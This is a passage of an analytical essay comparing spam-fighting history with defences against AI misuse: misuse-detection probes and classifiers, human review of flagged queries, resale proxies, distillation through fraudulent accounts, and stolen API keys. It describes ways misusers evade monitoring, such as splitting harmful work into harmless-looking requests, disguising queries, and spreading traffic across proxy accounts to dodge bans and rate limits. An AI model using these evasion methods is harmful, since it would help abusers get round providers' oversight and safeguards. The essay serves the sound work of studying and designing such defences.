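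*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for AI agents that the company Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe keeps a running memory of the session. The team trained it on sessions divided into short, separately labelled chunks so that it could learn to tell a harmful request from the refusal that follows. The probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large Chinese model that read the text, caught 72.7 per cent. Running the probe on an extra processor reduced the system's output by only 0.6 per cent. The team had set both monitors to flag up to 5 per cent of harmless sessions. That rate would mean a great many false alarms in ordinary traffic, but it should be lower for everyday customers because the harmless test sessions were deliberately difficult.

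### One misuse in 100,000 conversations

Graham's formula leaves out how common spam is, so it in effect assumes that half of all mail is spam. He did this because the proportion in his own mail changed from hour to hour, and he noted that a filter for something consistently rare should take the rarity into account. The assumption was close enough to the truth for email, but misuse makes up far less than half of AI model use.

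If a share *q* of all messages is abusive, and a filter catches a share *t* of those and wrongly flags a share *e* of the others, then

share of flags that are correct = *t* × *q* / (*t* × *q* + *e* × (1 − *q*))

The table applies this to ten million messages and an excellent filter that catches 99 per cent of abuse and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate messages.

| How common abuse is | Abusive messages caught | Honest messages flagged | Flags that are correct |
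|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all messages | 4,950,000 | 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

The filter is equally good in every row. In the first row, a mailbox provider can discard everything the filter flags and hardly anyone will complain. In the last row, the filter flags about 100 honest people for every abuser.

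The misuse rate of one in 100,000 is only an illustration. Bulk spam-writing may well be more common, and work on biological weapons is surely much rarer. But the same calculation applies to real systems. Anthropic's latest published filter flags 50 queries in every 100,000. If one of the 100,000 is real misuse, at most 2 per cent of the flags can be correct.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. Blocking a single answer does little harm, since the customer can rephrase the question or ask elsewhere, but closing an account can ruin a business. A provider can therefore let a classifier block answers by itself, but letting one flag close an account would be reckless. Even blocked answers add up for agents, which can send many requests. If each request has a 0.05 per cent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, an agent that sends 1,000 requests has a 39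 per cent chance of at least one. In practice false alarms cluster, so most customers never see one, while biologists and security testers see many.

Anthropic accepted many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* explains that, without safeguards, the model could hack as well as Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April was too dangerous for general release. At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic calls the harmless and low-risk requests it blocks as a precaution a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

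Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected the complaints that followed. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. If one session in 100,000 were misuse, a provider with a rate near 5 per cent would interrupt almost 5,000 sessions to stop it. That can be reasonable if the misuse might start an epidemic and the interrupted users still get an answer from a weaker model, but it would be absurd for catching advertisements. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that false alarms might increase while it adjusted the classifiers to new threats.

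### Reading the most suspicious 0.1 per cent

Even a weak flag can help a person decide where to look. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, builds a defence on this. They wrote it when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, and they assume that classifiers will stay easy to fool.

For biology, they would remove the dangerous knowledge from the main model and offer it in a separate one. Customers of that model would show a passport and pay perhaps five times the usual price. A varied group of classifiers would score every query, and human experts would read the most suspicious 0.1 per cent. The provider would permanently ban anyone they found working on a weapon or trying to jailbreak the model, and would report suspected weapon-makers to the FBI.

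Suppose a weapon project needs 100 queries and a skilled attacker disguises them so well that each has only a 5 per cent chance of reaching a reviewer who recognises it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4 per cent

An attacker who needs only one answer can keep trying until a safeguard fails. Greenblatt and Shlegeris instead assume that the attacker needs many answers and that the provider has to catch only one request.

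The reviewers' work would be tedious but affordable. If the biology model handles a million queries a month, reviewers read 1,000 of them, and on average five come from the attacker. At five minutes a query, that takes about 83 hours, or half of one person's month. Reading 0.1 per cent of a billion queries a month on a provider's main service would take around 500 people. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest reading only 0.01 per cent for cybercrime, which they don't think a provider can confine to a separate model. They think this could be enough because a criminal who gets some help with hacking does limited damage. By their rough estimate, keeping the total damage below $100 million might mean stopping all but 100,000 harmful queries.

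The 99.4 per cent chance of detection depends on two assumptions. The first is that a weapon project needs many queries. Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede that a few brilliant answers might be enough, though they doubt it, and with ten queries the chance of detection falls to 40 per cent. The second is that each query has an independent chance of being caught. This is more doubtful, since a disguise that gets past the classifiers once will probably do so again. They propose making the classifiers differ, for instance by hiding part of the text from some of them or rewording it at random, and banning people before they can practise. They would test this by having experts try to get 50 varied queries past the system undetected.

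If 200 groups tried, about one would still get through on average. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would therefore close the biology model, or spend much more on watching it, once the FBI had more than three open investigations.

### The missing context

Reviewers and classifiers can judge only what they are shown, and the harmful part of a plan may never reach the provider. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, with phishing as their main example. An email that asks someone to open a document before a deadline is ordinary in itself. The page behind the link makes it phishing, but the model is not given that page. To refuse all phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too.

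Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to propaganda and biology. A model can accurately summarise a news story, and the user can add the misleading framing afterwards. Most of the questions asked by someone making a biological weapon would be about biology in general. More generally, people can divide harmful work into parts that each look harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be placed where the harm arrives, such as in the recipient's email scanner.

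Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. At first they also listed sexual images of real people made without consent, but they dropped that exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. Many developers block all nudity instead, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff. This concession weakens their conclusion, because a model that can't distinguish good uses from bad can still refuse a whole subject if the subject is dangerous enough and few people need it. Anthropic did this with biology at Fable 5's launch. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) objects to their blanket claim on similar grounds, arguing that some measures belong in the model and others outside it.

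A provider also has more information than its model uses to answer a single request, including the whole conversation, the account's earlier conversations and any links between that account and others. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge this, and call retrospective detection "a far easier technical problem" than building safety into the model. An analyst can look at hundreds of queries together and can start from an attack that has already happened, such as a propaganda campaign whose posts appear in the provider's records. However, this kind of detection comes too late to stop that campaign from running.

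Vetting users in advance can supply some of the missing context. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives qualifying security professionals more advanced capabilities and fewer blocks. Without it, classifiers may interrupt work that many defenders do every day, such as analysing malware.

### AkiraBot's account

One provider had access to much of this context in the case of AkiraBot, the program that wrote a personal advertisement for every website it spammed. Each request looked like ordinary marketing, so classifiers for weapons and hacking had nothing to detect.

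The account as a whole looked odder. The program used only two API keys for all its targets, so someone reading 50 consecutive requests would have seen the same sales pitch rewritten for 50 unrelated businesses. That would have been reason enough to look up the advertised services, though not proof of abuse, since an honest marketing company might do the same. On the review site Trustpilot, people were already complaining that the sellers had spammed them.

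OpenAI acted only after SentinelOne reported the program. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* says the activity went unnoticed for four months and cites this as a sign that enforcement is often reactive. The activity may have lasted longer, since the count of 80,000 spammed sites comes from January 2025 logs, but SentinelOne found versions of the program dating from September 2024 up to its report in April 2025. OpenAI's statement on the case did not indicate whether its own monitoring had ever flagged the account.

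The websites did little better, with only 11,000 failures beside the 80,000 successes in the January logs. Because the wording was different every time, SentinelOne considered the advertised domain names the easiest thing left to block. In 2003, Graham had similarly suggested that the only answer to spam that read like ordinary mail might be a central list of the domains it advertised.

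## Hidden senders: open relays, botnets and resold model access

Filters and blocklists act on whoever appears to be sending, so spammers learned early to send through other people's machines. They used badly configured mail servers and later infected home computers, which they controlled from hosting companies that ignored complaints. Defenders closed each route differently. People who misuse AI models now hide behind others too, using stolen API keys or buying access from resellers with thousands of accounts.

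### Servers that forwarded mail for anyone

In the early 1990s most mail servers were *open relays*, meaning they would forward a message from anyone to anyone. The practice began as a courtesy when connections were unreliable and a message might need several hops to arrive. A spammer could send a relay one copy of a message with a long list of recipients, and the relay would send it to all of them. The recipients' servers received the mail from the relay's address instead of the spammer's.

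The relay's owner had left a setting unchanged, which at first did the owner little harm. Volunteers then built blocklists by trying to send a message through servers and listing the ones that forwarded it. Every mail server that used such a list refused all mail from the relay, including its owner's. This gave owners a good reason to fix the setting, for example when a university's staff could no longer email colleagues elsewhere.

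Software makers did as much by changing the default setting. From 1998, Sendmail, then the most widely used mail server program, did not forward strangers' mail unless the administrator enabled this. ORDB, one of the best-known lists of open relays, closed in December 2006 because spammers had mostly stopped using open relays.

### Infected home computers

Spammers had moved to botnets of infected home computers, which could deliver spam straight to the recipients' servers without a relay. Blocklisting put little pressure on the computers' owners. There were millions of them, their computers' network addresses kept changing, and most had never run a mail server, so they didn't notice when other servers refused mail from their computers.

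Their internet providers were better placed to act. Mail servers accept mail from one another on a numbered channel called port 25. Home users don't need it to send email, because their mail program logs in to their mailbox provider's server on a different port, and that server delivers the message. An internet provider can therefore block outgoing port 25 traffic from homes and inconvenience almost nobody except hobbyists who run their own mail servers.

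In 2004 an engineer at Comcast, the American cable company, estimated that its customers were sending about 800 million messages a day, of which only 100 million went through Comcast's own mail servers. Most of the rest was spam from infected machines. Comcast began blocking port 25 for suspect customers that year, and many providers later blocked it for all homes by default. A bot could still log in with the machine owner's password and send mail through a mail server, but the server's operator could then count the messages and close the account.

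### Cutting off the controllers

A botnet also depends on the servers that send it instructions. In 2008 the servers for several of the largest botnets, including Srizbi and Rustock, were at one hosting company, McColo, in San Jose, California. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the *Washington Post*, sent evidence to the two network companies that connected McColo to the internet, and on 11 November they cut it off.

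Rustock survived, and Microsoft went to court to shut it down. In March 2011 a federal judge allowed Microsoft, accompanied by US marshals, to remove Rustock's control servers from five hosting companies. About a million infected computers stopped receiving instructions.

Google's mail-filtering business measured the effect of the first action, and Symantec, a security company, measured the effect of the second. They counted different mail, so the numbers in the two columns aren't directly comparable.

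| | McColo, 2008 | Rustock, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| What the defenders removed | One host's internet connection | The control servers and the backup addresses |
| Spam just before | 100 (index) | About 52 billion messages a day |
| Spam just after | About 30 | About 33 billion a day |
| Months later | About 100 again, after four months | An average of 42 billion a day over 2011, down from 62 billion in 2010 |

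McColo's customers lost their connection but kept their infected computers. Four days later McColo came back online for several hours through another network, and Rustock's operators used the time to move their controls abroad. Srizbi's software had a built-in way to find new control servers, and its operators regained control of the botnet within about two weeks.

When Microsoft seized the Rustock botnet's servers in 2011, it also blocked the addresses that the botnet's software would have tried next, and worked with internet providers to clean the infected machines. Rustock did not come back. The seizure was not the only cause of the lower spam volume, which had already been falling since a large pharmacy affiliate programme closed in the autumn of 2010.

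### The market for resold access

The closest thing to McColo in the AI business is the resale proxy, known in China as a "transfer station". American providers don't offer their models there, so the proxies sell access to them. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT, which they advertise openly.

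Proxies buy accounts from suppliers who have got them through the providers' identity checks, and replace any that a provider closes. Qian lists individual programmers, companies and smaller resellers among the proxies' customers. Most of them want help writing software.

*Adversarial Distillation* (CNAS, 2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, found that the leading reseller of Claude on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another large proxy lists a "ban cost" among its running expenses.

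Qian puts the usual price at 10 to 30 per cent of the official price. Proxies can charge this little partly because they collect free credits for new accounts, buy other people's unused allowances, and split one flat-rate subscription among several customers. Some of the accounts were bought with stolen cards, though nobody knows how many. Proxies may also sell records of their customers' conversations as training data for other models. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from these sales, but Qian could not confirm that proxies do this systematically.

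If a reseller collects its customers' conversations to train another model, it undermines one way of detecting distillation, which is to look for strange traffic such as thousands of variations on one question. Conversations collected from working programmers don't show this pattern, because every request was genuine when the customer sent it.

English-language resellers seem to be much smaller. Okta, a company that sells login software, found one that charged 5 to 15 per cent of official prices. The reseller said it paid for the tokens with cloud companies' promotional credits. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 872 active users. A second reseller Okta examined had fewer than 1,000.

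Customers don't always get the model they pay for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 proxies that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested three closely, comparing answers from 24 of the models on offer with known "fingerprints" of the official versions. Eleven failed and three more looked doubtful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly when the team bought access from Google, but only about 37 per cent through each of the three proxies.

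A failed fingerprint is evidence, but not proof, that the proxy substituted another model, and the team didn't test 14 of the proxies. Cheated customers have little recourse, because anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the services had closed by the time the paper appeared.

### Copying models through false accounts

Training data is probably the most valuable thing anyone has taken through these proxies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes the campaigns that used some 24,000 false accounts and 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

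The companies bought access from proxies that Anthropic calls "hydra clusters". One proxy, which had more than 20,000 accounts, mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. It also spread the requests across cloud companies that sell Claude, so no single ban could stop the copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

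Anthropic still traced the requests. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests, and metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own systems. This evidence comes from the injured party, but it is much more specific than a complaint about heavy use.

The benefit to the copiers is harder to establish. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used to train its R1 model. A third of that total would be roughly 8 to 20 times as large as DeepSeek's set, which is one order of magnitude at most, though CNAS says even a third would be larger "by orders of magnitude". DeepSeek made under 1 per cent of the exchanges, which on the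 same estimate comes to less than 4 billion tokens. MiniMax's share looks large enough to matter, but CNAS concedes that nobody outside these companies can measure how much their models improved.

The practice continued after the February disclosure. In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). The accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, too few for a per-account limit to catch. Anthropic later counted 151 million exchanges for Alibaba between May and July, about five times the June figure.

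### Stolen keys

Other resellers send their customers' requests through someone else's access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated for clients.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a case in which thieves made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, or about 17 per second. In another case, a reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim company with almost $1 million in charges. The reseller would have needed nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much, but it could profit from far fewer because the victim was paying for the tokens.

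Thieves are also specialising, as spammers did. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some groups now concentrate on breaking in while others run the proxies that resell the access. Google expects criminals to prefer this business to the older one of mining cryptocurrency on hijacked computers.

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) examined one batch of stolen data that criminals released in August, taken from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The batch contained dozens of working API keys, and thousands of working login sessions for technology and AI companies. A thief with a stolen session can continue as the logged-in user without entering a password or a second code.

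An API key left in public code is like an open relay, because its owner made a careless mistake and can correct it. A key stolen by malware is more like an infected home computer, whose owner probably doesn't know anything is wrong.

### Caps, scans and narrower keys

Blocklists worked on relay owners because they gave careless owners something to lose. API key owners already have plenty to lose, so more punishment is unlikely to help. They mainly lack a warning before the bill arrives and safe default settings.

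KPMG, the consultancy, describes a three-person software team in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month with Google. Thieves used the team's key to run up more than $82,000 in charges in 48 hours. Google had in effect created an open relay through a default setting, which KPMG says made matters worse because it could let an old, publicly visible key created for a service such as Maps also access Gemini.

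The thieves spent $82,000 in 48 hours, or about $1,700 an hour. A spending cap of $1,800 a month, ten times the team's normal bill, would have stopped them after roughly an hour. Such a cap would do little harm to an honest customer in most months, but it could shut down a small company's product on the day it became popular. A provider could reduce that risk by warning customers well before they reach the cap and letting them raise it quickly.

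Spending caps protect big customers less. A bank that spends $100,000 a day on AI models has to set its cap higher than that, which leaves room for a large theft. In several of Google's cases, the intruders controlled the victim's cloud account and switched on AI services that the company had never used. Someone with that much control could also raise a cap. To prevent this, raising a cap would have to require a second person's approval, or at least a fresh check that a stolen login session can't pass.

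Sugue reports that Google's advice includes scanning code for exposed keys and restricting what each key can do. Scanning finds keys that people publish by mistake but not those that malware copies from a laptop. Restricting keys helps in both cases. Kirk recommends making a key work only from its owner's known network addresses, so that a thief elsewhere can't use it.

Restricting an API key to its owner's servers is the closest equivalent to blocking port 25. Most business software calls a model from a few fixed servers, so its owner doesn't need the key to work anywhere else. A provider could restrict new keys by default and let customers remove the restriction. Programmers who work on laptops from changing locations would need an exception, much as hobbyists with mail servers did. For these programmers, Okta suggests credentials that expire soon after they are issued, which leaves a thief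 little time to sell them.

All of these measures inconvenience customers somewhat, and providers have only a mixed incentive to impose them, because they still earn revenue from stolen access if the victim pays the bill. Requiring providers to bear fraudulent charges above a modest limit would make the company that chooses the default settings responsible for preventing theft. Some customers would then take less care of their keys, and a few would falsely report thefts to avoid paying, but card-issuing banks manage both problems.

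### Legitimate resellers and cloud platforms

Many people legitimately use models through another company's service, but people trying to copy a model can use the same services to hide. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services, and companies such as OpenRouter give software makers one connection to many models.

CNAS explains that a developer may see little of how its model is used when customers reach it through another company. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' prompts or the answers with the model's developer. Routing companies may send requests under their own credentials, so the developer sees the router's name instead of the customer's. If someone copying a model uses several routes at once, each company has only part of the evidence.

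After internet providers blocked port 25, home users' mail had to pass through a server whose operator knew which customer had sent it and could act on complaints. Other mail servers didn't need to know the customer's name. An AI developer could similarly ask its resellers to attach a stable code to each customer's requests, limit how much each customer could send, and investigate when the developer reported suspicious activity under a code. The reseller could withhold the customer's identity from the developer, and a cloud platform could also withhold the content of the requests, unless there was serious evidence of abuse.

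CNAS doubts that routing companies have much incentive to police their users, since they earn money on every request. Internet providers had little incentive either until other networks began refusing their customers' mail. Model developers have similar leverage over routing companies, which would have nothing to sell without the models. They have less leverage over the big cloud companies, which are often also their investors or suppliers. Another obstacle is the Stored Communications Act, an American law on the privacy of electronic messages, which restricts what providers can disclose about their customers. CNAS wants the government to make clear that providers may share warning signs such as network addresses.

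These measures do not affect people who run routing software on their own computers, or proxy operators who never intended to follow the rules. But their requests still have to go to a model, and whoever runs the model can examine them.

### Taking resellers to court

Microsoft has used much the same legal method against sellers of stolen AI access as it used against botnets. Its first big botnet case, against Waledac in 2010, began with a secret filing in a federal court in Virginia, where the company that manages all .com addresses has its headquarters. The judge ordered that company to disable 277 of Waledac's addresses before the operators knew of the case, even though Microsoft could not name any defendants at the time.

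In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unknown people in the same court. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), they belonged to a group it calls Storm-2139, which collected API keys that customers had left exposed. The group used the keys to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own, and sold access along with instructions for making forbidden content. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the group's business.

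Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It brings claims under laws against computer intrusion, racketeering, trademark abuse and the circumvention of copyright protection, plus two claims under Virginia law. Several of these claims also appeared in the botnet cases. Microsoft argues that the court has authority over defendants abroad partly because they chose web addresses and a server that depended on computers in Virginia.

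The seizure frightened the group. Members speculated about who the defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft takes this reaction as evidence that the seizure was a powerful deterrent. It may have deterred these people, but Microsoft published no before-and-after figures for stolen-key abuse comparable to the spam counts around the Rustock seizure. Google's cases show that the trade was flourishing in 2026.

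The suit also had an advantage over a case against many transfer stations, because using a stolen key is plainly unauthorised. A proxy that opens accounts under false names and pays for its tokens has broken the provider's terms, and CNAS thinks it has probably committed crimes such as wire fraud, but the provider may struggle to prove its losses.

Congress dealt with a similar difficulty in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. The Act lets internet access providers harmed by illegal spam sue the sender without proving the cost of each message. Recipients cannot sue under it. A court can award up to $100 for every message with a forged origin, and can triple the total if the spammer used hijacked computers or opened email accounts automatically in bulk.

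These suits produced very large judgments, but plaintiffs collected less than they were awarded. Facebook won an $873 million judgment against one spammer in 2008 and admitted that the spammer would probably never be able to pay. The law was more useful for obtaining court orders, and botnet suits such as the Waledac case relied on it as one of several grounds.

American proposals against resellers in 2026 depend almost entirely on the government. In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale (quoted in AP, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). In the memo, the administration commits to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate and developing best practices, but on punishment it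 promises only to "explore a range of measures". China's embassy called the accusations "pure slander" (Uren, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a day earlier goes further. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), it would give the government 180 days to identify the companies that copy models and the "fraudulent account network providers" that supply them. The government would publish a list of the attackers, then decide whether to restrict exports to the companies it had identified. The president could also choose to freeze those companies' assets.

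| | CAN-SPAM Act, 2003 | Model theft bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Internet access providers, states and federal agencies | The federal government |
| Against whom | Spammers and businesses that knowingly use them | Foreign copiers and the networks that supply them with accounts |
| Main penalties | Damages per message and court orders | Public listing, export restrictions and frozen assets |
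| Main weakness | Spammers who are abroad or can't pay | Depends on relations with China |

CNAS notes that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat API answers as a controlled export, so a company listed under export restrictions might still be able to buy them lawfully. A second bill would close that gap.

A right to sue modelled on CAN-SPAM, with a fixed sum for each fraudulent account, would let a provider act without waiting for the federal government. At $100 an account, Anthropic could have claimed $2.4 million over the February campaigns, which is little to a large AI company but a lot to most proxies. The law would need to define fraud narrowly, or a provider could threaten to sue a student who signed up for a free trial twice.

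### If replacements appear within hours

Qian doubts that any of this will achieve much. When a provider bans a proxy's accounts, suppliers can set up a replacement "within hours", because the account sellers and customers remain. The software is free, and 11 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified ran on the same family of programs. By contrast, McColo's customers needed months to recover their old volume.

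Uren similarly argues that the market would survive even if every AI laboratory stopped copying, because university staff, hobbyists and companies all pay for access. Uren thinks that only something close to a total ban would work. Uren considers pressure on particular companies more promising but unlikely, because Washington doesn't want to upset its relations with Beijing. The Alibaba campaign supports this view, since it began the day before the White House memo and continued for six weeks afterwards.

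Prices also support it. A proxy that charges 10 per cent of the official rate could raise its price ninefold and still be cheaper than the provider. Even then it would keep many of its Chinese customers, who can't buy from the provider.

But the website is the cheapest part of the business to replace. A proxy also needs accounts, and each time the provider closes one, the proxy loses it along with any credit it holds. The discount depends on free credits, shared subscriptions and stolen keys, and providers and cloud companies could cut off much of that supply without help from a court or from China. Better default settings did more lasting damage to open relays than any lawsuit, and they didn't require anyone to find the spammers.

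The companies that connect and protect these websites could also help, as McColo's network suppliers did. So far their response has been uneven. Okta reported the reseller with 872 active users to Cloudflare, which shielded the reseller's sites from view. Cloudflare put a warning in front of one address and declined to act on another.

Spam fighters could judge a takedown by counting messages the next morning. Only proxy operators can count resold requests, but anyone can check their prices. If the going rate for Claude rose from 10 to 50 per cent of the official price and stayed there for months, the measures against resale would be working, at least against people who buy resold access because it is cheap.

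## Cutting off payments to spammers and to sellers of AI abuse

A spammer can rent another botnet and a resale proxy can buy more accounts, but both need a way to collect customers' money. In 2010, most people who bought spam-advertised goods paid by card, and few banks were willing to handle the payments. That made banking a *chokepoint*, a resource that an abusive business needs, can get from only a few suppliers, and would find slow or expensive to replace.

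### Five parties to a card payment

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains how a card payment passes between the cardholder, the merchant, their two banks, and a card network such as Visa.

1. The cardholder enters a card number on the merchant's checkout page.
2. The merchant sends the number and the price to its acquiring bank.
3. The acquiring bank uses the card network to ask the cardholder's bank, called the *issuing bank*, to approve the payment.
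4. The issuing bank looks at which bank is asking, what country it is in, and what the merchant sells, which a four-digit category code indicates. If it approves, it sets the money aside.
5. About a day later, the issuing bank sends the money to the acquiring bank, which pays the merchant.

Customers can dispute a charge months later. If the merchant has disappeared by then, the acquiring bank has to cover the refund. Banks therefore classify some businesses as high-risk, including online pharmacies and pornography sites. Many banks refuse these merchants. Those that accept them may charge 10 per cent or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop can pay under 2 per cent. They also commonly hold back 10 per cent of the merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover possible refunds or fines.

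A merchant who loses the account may lose this reserve too. If a pharmacy programme sells $12 million of pills a year and its bank holds back 10 per cent for 180 days, the reserve is about $590,000. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, estimated in a reader comment on Krebs on Security (2012) that such programmes keep only 10 to 20 per cent of their sales as net revenue. Losing the reserve would therefore cost this programme between a quarter and a half of a year's net revenue, in addition to any lost sales.

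### Three banks behind 95 per cent of the spam

In the Viagra advertisement example at the start, the buyer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. To find out how many banks handled such payments, Levchenko and colleagues attempted 120 purchases from spam-advertised shops, using a different prepaid Visa card for each. In 76 cases the payment got far enough for the team to identify the merchant's bank from the card issuer's records. They found only 13 banks, three of which served the shops behind more than 95 per cent of the spam for drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software.

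The team then considered which resource defenders should try to take away. They measured the damage to a spammer's business as

damage = cost of replacing the resource + revenue lost in the meantime

and compared domains, hosting and banks.

| Resource | Largest supplier's share of the spam | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40% (a Russian registrar) | Minutes, and often less than $1 |
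| Web hosting | Just over 10% (a Romanian company) | A new server on demand, from about $30 a month |
| Acquiring bank | Over 60% (a bank in Azerbaijan) | Days or weeks, set-up fees, and perhaps the loss of the reserve |

Domain registrars are a weaker target than banks because losing a domain interrupts far fewer sales. A programme selling $12 million a year takes in about $230 in the ten minutes it might need to replace a domain, so the switch costs it next to nothing. Three weeks without a bank would interrupt $690,000 of sales. Spammers could still change banks, and several large programmes did so in early 2011, but in four months of further purchases the researchers found only one bank they hadn't already seen.

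Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressure on the acquiring banks would work quickly, and it wasn't clear that selling these goods was illegal in the banks' home countries. They proposed instead that American issuing banks refuse certain categories of online payment to any bank on a list. A modest number of test purchases could keep the list current, and adding a bank would take less time than a merchant needed to find a new bank. American issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

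### What complaints achieved

Visa put pressure on acquiring banks in June 2011 by explicitly classifying pharmacies as high-risk, naming the sale of counterfeit goods as an example of an illegal transaction, and raising its fines. A drug or software company could now buy a fake of its own product, trace the merchant account that received the money, and complain to Visa. Visa would warn the merchant's bank, which could contest the complaint, act on it, or face escalating fines. The manager of one pharmacy programme, quoted by Krebs on Security, wrote that from November 2011 the fines were $25,000 for every domain selling Viagra and other protected brands.

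McCoy and colleagues measured the effect using two years of attempted purchases from 40 affiliate programmes, 429 of which succeeded out of 676, and records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The team then checked where the programme's next sale went, and did the same for accounts that had disappeared without any complaint they knew of.

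| Next purchase from the same programme | Account disappeared without a complaint (185) | Account disappeared after a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No later purchase succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints clearly caused merchants to lose their banks, but whether they also stopped sales depended on the product. Purchases failed altogether after 6 of 16 complaints about software (38 per cent), but after only 4 of 32 about pharmacies (13 per cent). Without complaints, the failure rate for both was 18 per cent, so on this evidence alone, complaints did not make pharmacy purchases more likely to fail. The numbers are small, and some purchases may have failed only because the shop recognised the researchers as test buyers.

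Messages from people in the trade strengthen the case for cutting off payments. In late November 2011 the operators of OEMPay, an affiliate programme for pirated software, told their affiliates that their bank had "stopped working" and that they were closing while they looked for another. Someone wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later someone reported that all the programmes had closed. Pharmacy affiliates complained of declined payments everywhere, and one wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

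### Why the software pirates closed and the pharmacies didn't

Most of the difference came from one software company, which McCoy and colleagues don't name but Thomas, Huang and colleagues identify as Microsoft in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*. Microsoft targeted every programme at once, along with every new merchant account that a programme opened. A bank that took on a risky customer could expect trouble within weeks, so it had little reason to do so. Savage told Krebs that the company had all but shut down the market for pirated software overnight. Microsoft was also lucky that one of the four Latvian, Russian and German banks that processed most of these payments was caught up in a banking crisis at about the same time.

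Pharmacies were a bigger, richer and more experienced business, and their opponents complained about only some of their accounts. Programmes with several banks could move sales from one to another. One programme, 33Drugs, used four banks over half a year. Another, PharmCash, lost two merchant accounts after complaints in November 2011, opened two more at the same banks, lost those as well, and moved to two banks in China.

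Merchants also discovered that only a brand's owner could complain about fakes of that brand. Two software programmes survived by removing the complaining company's products and continuing to sell everyone else's. Pharmacies began to replace Viagra with sildenafil, its generic equivalent. This avoided the trademark, but fewer American customers knew the generic name.

### Spotting the test buyer

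A complaint needs a successful test purchase, so merchants tried to turn away the testers. Fourteen pharmacy programmes phoned new customers to confirm their orders. Some shops refused cards whose first six digits identified a bank the researchers used. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription, or sold only to existing customers.

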